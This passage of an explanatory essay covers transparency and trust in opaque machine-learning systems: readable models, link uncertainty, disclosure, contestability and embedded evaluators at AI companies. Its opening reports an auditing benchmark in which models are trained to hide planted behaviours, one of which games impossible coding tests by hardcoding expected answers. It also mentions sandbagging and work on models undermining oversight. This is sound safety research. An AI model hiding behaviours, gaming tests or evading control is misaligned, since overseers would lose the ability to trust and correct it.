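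The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a helper model write many different texts for the target model to continue, which required no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or changed internal activations helped less. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

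Internal evidence sometimes gave the agent the right idea. Through conversation alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which found features related to regulation and criticism of governments, it identified the bias in 8 of 16. With one of the prompting tools, it did so 15 times. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. When the researchers altered activations to make models more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

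For these models, better testing found more faults than looking inside did. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even by the standards of early 2026, and a more capable one might make better use of the internal evidence. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model.

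### Models that need no separate explanation

The pneumonia researchers could correct the logistic regression model because they could read it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models whenever the stakes are high, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted in a way that makes it useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. Such a model is its own explanation, so no one has to establish the accuracy of a second program, and the transparency regress never starts.

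Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and needs more than 130 inputs. She reports that a list of three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. A judge who reads the list can see that it ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know. A short list also leaves less room for clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

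A readable model can still be wrong. The asthma rule was clear, but only someone with medical knowledge could see why it was dangerous. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who could read the whole formula corrected its worst mistake less than people who couldn't.

### What does readability cost?

Rudin dismisses as a myth the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results and correcting the data made a much bigger difference.

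Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia with a more flexible readable model. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the patient's probability of dying, g converts it to a risk score (the logarithm of the odds), and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, changes the score. Each fᵢⱼ shows how a pair of features changes the score, and people can view it as a coloured grid. Adding one point to the score multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

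On 4,352 test patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (a large set of small decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, describes it as equal to the best neural networks from the original project. The model had only 56 terms, and reading them revealed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk.

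Other comparisons also found that readable models lose little or no accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models of this kind with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate than opaque ones.

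More recent results favour opaque models somewhat more. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen data sets. A version of Caruana's additive model ranked above random forests but below boosted trees. The ranking reflects how often one model beats another, not by how much, so a small but consistent advantage can look large.

Boosted trees are no longer the best opaque models either. TabPFN is a pretrained neural network that can make predictions from a new table without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN on 49 data sets, against 0.828 for a standard boosted-tree program. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of such networks at two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a newer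 version of TabPFN beat a leading boosted-tree program on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets.

These three studies compare opaque models with one another. But if readable models at best roughly match boosted trees, choosing a readable one now probably means scoring a few percentage points lower on many tables. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on what people can correct once they can read the model. The benchmarks don't measure this benefit, because their test cases come from the same data as their training cases, and on such a test the asthma rule would raise a model's score.

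An organisation that wants a readable model also has to find one that performs well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. On classification tasks, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a data set didn't reliably predict which would do well. Methods that search for very simple models took much longer to train.

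Using a readable model sacrifices more accuracy on photographs, because a pixel has no meaning of its own. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) points out that large, complex models produced many of the breakthroughs in image recognition, speech and language. Rudin accepts that deep networks perform much better on images, but she thinks developers can build some readability into them without losing accuracy. Her group has made classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples. People can see which examples the classifier used, but an ordinary convolutional network still determines which parts count as similar.

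Readable models can also grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues trained another additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, reading it would take 74 hours, while the pneumonia model would take less than an hour. Caruana and colleagues therefore showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. The whole model is opaque to a doctor who has only a few minutes, even though anyone can understand a single term.

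### Is opacity the main obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, more than opacity, keeps people from learning about the world from machine learning. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. She compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

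Doctors already have extensive evidence relating the appearance of a mole to melanoma, so Sullivan thinks they can use the skin-cancer network that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017 to learn which moles need attention. Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records, was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests is a poor indicator of who has it. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and it is less clear what anyone can learn from it about disease.

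The last network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that because the three networks are equally opaque, the differences in how much people can learn from them come from the evidence around them.

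Sullivan's comparison shows that opacity doesn't account for the differences and that people can learn something from an opaque model, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. The evidence that melanomas look different from ordinary moles doesn't establish that a particular network responds to a lesion's appearance. That evidence would be the same if the network had learned to recognise rulers, so someone has to find out, at least roughly, what the network responds to. Sullivan's position allows for this, because she says that understanding is possible only if the model is not completely opaque at the highest level. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she adds that higher stakes call for more transparency as well as more outside evidence.

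Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the missing knowledge is usually about the causal mechanism behind a pattern the model has found. The asthma rule fits this description. The records left little doubt that asthmatic patients died less often, but they didn't show that intensive care was the reason.

### Finding one fault and ruling out the rest

One dangerous rule was enough for the pneumonia researchers to reject the neural network, but to approve it they would have had to know that it contained no others. An explanation can establish that a model has a particular fault once an experiment has confirmed it, but even after a hundred explanations that reveal no fault, the next one still could.

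The results from *AuditBench* give an idea of the difference. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and that auditors never report one that isn't there. If they find a behaviour, they can be certain that the model has it. If they find nothing, their confidence depends on how often they find behaviours that do exist. With the best tool's success rate of 58%, the chance that the model still has a hidden behaviour is

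0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

On the hardest models, the tools' average success rate was 22%, which leaves a chance of 8%. Auditors would learn little from such an audit.

Real auditors also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities at first flagged all three harmless models. A suspicious explanation therefore needs confirmation before anyone rejects a model because of it. *AuditBench* can't show how often its agent would flag a harmless model, since every model in it had a planted behaviour.

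Neither testing nor inspection can prove that a model has no faults. But if a model passes every test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail on similar cases. An inspection that finds nothing gives no comparable limit unless researchers have measured how often the method finds faults of the relevant kind, which they can do only for faults they already know about.

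A model small enough to read in full is a partial exception. Any reader can see that Rudin's three rules ignore the seriousness of the crime, or that the 56-term pneumonia model has no term for pregnancy. But reading the whole model doesn't show which terms are faults. Caruana and colleagues could see that a history of chest pain lowered the risk their model predicted. They suspected that patients with chest pain had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they would have had to investigate how hospitals treated those patients to find out.

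## Can openness about how a system was built and tested earn trust instead?

Much of what a doctor needs to know before relying on a program concerns how people built and tested it, including who chose the training data, what they counted as a correct answer, who tested the program and what they did when it failed. The people involved can disclose all of this even if nobody can follow the program's computations. Several philosophers, and more recently some regulators and AI companies, have therefore proposed judging an opaque system by its makers, its tests and its overseers.

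### Design publicity

In a 2021 reply to Durán and Jongsma, Ferrario recommended a kind of disclosure called design publicity, which has four parts. He applied it to the skin-cancer network that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017.

The makers first state their values, meaning the system's goal and the standards they want it to meet. The skin network was meant to give a reliable label with a confidence score, so that doctors could avoid both unnecessary treatment and missed cancers. Its makers also hoped people would one day use it to check their own skin with a phone.

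Next, the makers explain how they translated these goals into a program. They describe how they selected the photographs, how much the lighting and the patients' ethnic groups varied, and how they derived the network's 757 categories from dermatologists' classification of skin diseases.

The part on performance covers test results and their limits. Esteva's group tested the network and dermatologists on telling common skin cancers from seborrhoeic keratoses, and melanomas from ordinary moles. Neither task involved telling a melanoma from a seborrhoeic keratosis, which the two language models failed to do for the ear. A doctor who read this part carefully would know that the test results don't cover her patient's case.

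The last part is consistency over time. The makers explain how retraining changes the outputs, and might even show a patient how successive versions labeled the same lesion. This would have been useful for Transpara, a breast-screening program whose update lowered the scores of some women with cancer.

Ferrario thinks patients need only some of this information. They probably don't care that Esteva's group started from a network Google had trained on everyday objects, but they may well want to know that the resulting system draws on dermatologists' expertise. In 2021, computational reliabilism had no list of what the makers of a neural network should report. Ferrario's proposal supplies one, but a doctor still needs a reason to believe what the makers report.

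### Claims that someone can check

A company could complete all four parts of design publicity without committing itself to anything. Suppose one company writes, "We trained our network on diverse skin and tested it rigorously." Another writes that its network missed 9 of 300 melanomas, including 5 of the 40 on dark skin, and that any hospital may rerun the test on the same photographs. The second company may be lying too, but a hospital could find out. Its figures also show that the network misses about 13% of melanomas on dark skin and under 2% of the others, so a doctor knows when to be careful.

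The first statement reassures doctors but gives them little evidence. If 95% of companies with a reliable network would publish it, and so would 90% of those with an unreliable one, reading it should raise a doctor's odds that the network is reliable by about 6%. Trust based on this statement is mostly unwarranted, in Jacovi and colleagues' terms, because the company would probably have written the same sentence about a worse network. If another hospital repeated the second company's test and got similar results, that would be much stronger evidence, because far fewer unreliable networks would pass.

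Most readers will never check a developer's claims, and they don't need to if somebody else can check, has a reason to look for mistakes and is free to publish them. The researchers in Michigan could contradict Epic's figures for its sepsis program because their own hospital used the program and had the patients' records.

### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach argues that methods for opening black boxes still do little for most observers. He thinks it is more useful to recognise that AI is part of a socio-technical system that mediates people's trust, and to make that whole system more trustworthy. For a patient whom DERM sends home, the system would include the company that makes the program, the bodies that approve it, and the hospital that follows up its mistakes. This fits his view that trust requires transparency, if people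 can see how the institutions work even when they can't see how the network does.

This approach avoids the dispute about whether anyone can trust an algorithm, because the patient trusts people. But in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque programs break the chain of people that such trust depends on.

Scientists rely on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. No member of a large research team can vouch for the whole result, so each has to trust the others to be honest and careful. Peer review and other controls reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, since someone has to trust the reviewers. This kind of trust is appropriate only toward a person who can take responsibility. Scientists can rely on an instrument as long as somebody understands it and answers for it, as when a biologist who doesn't know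 how her microscope works trusts the people who do.

Koskinen says nobody can take full, informed responsibility for what a neural network does, because even its developers can't follow how it works. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well, but objects that their tests justify only reliance and don't address responsibility.

She illustrates the danger with a small, brightly coloured patch designed by Brown and colleagues. When someone puts a printed copy of it in a scene, image classifiers label the scene "toaster", and it isn't entirely clear why. A scientist will notice if a program labels a seagull a toaster, but may miss a less absurd mistake.

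Koskinen argues that although human minds are also opaque, scientists expect a colleague to justify a claim with reasons that others can examine, and don't accept a hunch. An opaque program's result may come without such reasons. She sees no problem when a program only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means, as they did with baricitinib.

Koskinen is right that disclosure can't fully restore the chain. Developers may publish everything they know and still not know why the network labelled the ear as it did. But people don't usually seem to demand full responsibility, and a patient can still hold someone to a more limited kind. Before anyone understood how aspirin worked, its manufacturers could answer for its purity, its dose and what they said about its side effects. Similarly, the researchers who ran the Swedish screening trial can answer for how they assigned the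 women to groups and counted the cancers. Their results give reasons that others can examine, though these are better reasons to trust the program overall than to trust any single output.

### The right to contest a decision

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes outward from functional transparency. Outward transparency is fairly easy to achieve and means honesty about why people built a system, what it can do, and whether a customer is talking to a machine. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings and is often impossible to achieve. In those cases, Walmsley tentatively suggests, a right to contest decisions could take its place, because people can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it.

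Walmsley describes several ways to let people contest a system or its decisions. A person can review the decision, as when a judge treats a risk score as one piece of evidence that the defence may dispute. Developers can ask test groups whether they find a system accurate and fair before anyone uses it. And a system that learns from feedback can treat a successful challenge as an error to avoid, much as a music service learns from the songs a listener dislikes. Walmsley admits that this comparison is limited, because a defendant can't simply mark his own risk score as too high, and suggests instead counting how often parole boards overrule the program.

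A right to contest a decision is most useful when there is an independent way to check it. A patient who doubts the label "harmless" can ask for a biopsy. But if a judge detains a man because COMPAS gave him a high risk score, he can't show that he would not have offended if released.

Walmsley points out that discrimination is also harder to prove in a single case than across many. Angwin and colleagues compared risk scores with later arrests and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher-risk. They could show this without access to the program's workings, but no individual defendant could tell from their finding whether his own score was too high. Human reviewers may not help him much if they tend to defer to the program, so he needs to know something about how it used his data.

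European law now gives people a right to some of this information. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

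The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, since she couldn't understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret can't decide on its own to withhold it. It must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

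The court connected this right with the right to contest the decision, since she can hardly dispute an assessment without knowing what it was based on. The court's suggestion also works for opaque programs. Suppose the company tells her that she would have passed with two more years at her current address. Even if nobody can follow the program, a regulator with access to it can check this claim by changing the address history and running the program again. She might then show that the company had her address wrong, or argue that time at an address shouldn't count. The explanation wouldn't show whether people who move often pay their bills less reliably, so she would also need evidence about the program's accuracy.

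### What AI companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a company's main model, and the rest cover the model itself and how people use it. Although the index is named for transparency, it mostly measures disclosure.

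The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model. It didn't do so in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

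The findings about tests matter most for trust. Companies usually published a wide range of results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without being able to answer new ones, so readers can't tell how well a high score reflects a model's ability.

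IBM's score of 95 shows that outsiders have more material to check, but the index doesn't measure how often IBM's model is wrong, so a high score isn't evidence of a reliable model either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored around five times as many points on data, labour and computing as the rest. Business customers can perhaps insist on answers before they sign a contract, which members of the public can't do.

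### When honesty costs trust

Disclosure can lower trust even when it is honest. In 2025, Schilke and Reimann published 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, analysts, artists and investment funds, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't.

Disclosing the use of AI reduced trust however the disclosure was worded in the tests, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but didn't disappear, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to people seeing AI as a less legitimate way of doing the work.

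The experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, so they don't show how patients would react to a hospital that published its program's error rates. They also don't show that the loss of trust was a mistake. Students who hear "I used AI to grade these essays" learn something true and relevant, but they don't learn how accurate the grades are, so they have to rely on their general opinion of AI. The professor who says nothing may also get trust she hasn't earned, if her students assume she read every essay herself.

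The results do show why voluntary disclosure is unreliable. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a professor by 10 points, and exposure by someone else lowers it by 20. If she cares only about trust, she is better off keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above one half. A rule requiring disclosure will therefore work much better if someone is likely to notice when people break it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

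Companies also have reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's models would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In October 2026 Anthropic therefore began giving six people from METR access similar to its own employees'. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

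METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories they agreed on beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for evaluators to work inside a company instead of testing the finished model. A model can cause harm within the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to warnings and whether monitoring covers every use of the model, and a heat map or test score would not reveal a gap in that monitoring.

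METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators read a private version of the report Anthropic had published in August 2026, along with much other unpublished data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report couldn't have established this themselves.

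A second assessment shows the limits of such openness. METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, the company could remove anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than it had under the October terms.

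METR was free to say that this had happened, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where the published argument is incomplete, but they can't accept the conclusion without trusting METR. This is trust in responsible people, as Koskinen requires, and it is justified only to the extent that METR is independent and competent.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

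Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. Gyges's criticism on this point seems right. METR's disagreement about the early-warning threshold is some evidence that it can still reach unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

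OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will each examine an agreed topic, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the kind of access an employee has.

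Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that it obtained the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work publicly. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. Because Apollo could disclose this, the public will know that if it finds no problem, the result offers little reassurance. Without that disclosure, the same result might have suggested that the models were safe.

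### Value judgements in reliable outputs

Evaluators can confirm that a program's forecasts are accurate and still miss value judgements that patients need to know about. Véliz and colleagues point out that even a program that only diagnoses may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body. A hidden judgement about pain and survival, as in their chemotherapy example, may leave a patient unable to give informed consent.

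Suppose a program compares two cancer treatments for a patient. She would live about 20 months in considerable pain with the stronger one, or about 15 months, mostly without pain, with the milder one. The program counts a month in pain as 0.8 of a month without it, so it scores the stronger treatment at 20 × 0.8 = 16 and the milder one at 15, and recommends the stronger one. But the patient would count a month in pain as 0.6, which lowers the stronger treatment's score to 12, so she should choose the milder one by her own values.

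Both forecasts may be accurate, so comparing them with patients' outcomes would not reveal the problem. Counting how often doctors agree with the recommendation would not reveal it either, if most doctors also put the figure near 0.8. The recommendation is wrong for this patient because it depends on a judgment about her life that she should have made herself.

Ferrario's statement of values would help here if the developers published the 0.8, but they may not know it. If the program learned from thousands of past treatment decisions, the figure may reflect what earlier doctors tended to prefer. Koskinen's objection is strongest in that case, because no one chose the figure and so no one can defend it.

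An outsider can sometimes work out the figure without looking inside the program. Suppose the program takes the two forecasts as inputs. A tester keeps the forecast for the milder treatment at 15 months and gradually shortens the forecast for the stronger one. The recommendation changes at 18.75 months, so the figure is 15 ÷ 18.75 = 0.8. A real program would probably weigh many factors besides pain, so the tester would need many more runs and might miss some of the factors.

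Once the doctor knows the figure, she can tell the patient that the recommendation assumes it. Better still, she could use the program only for its forecasts and ask the patient how she would weigh five extra months against the pain.
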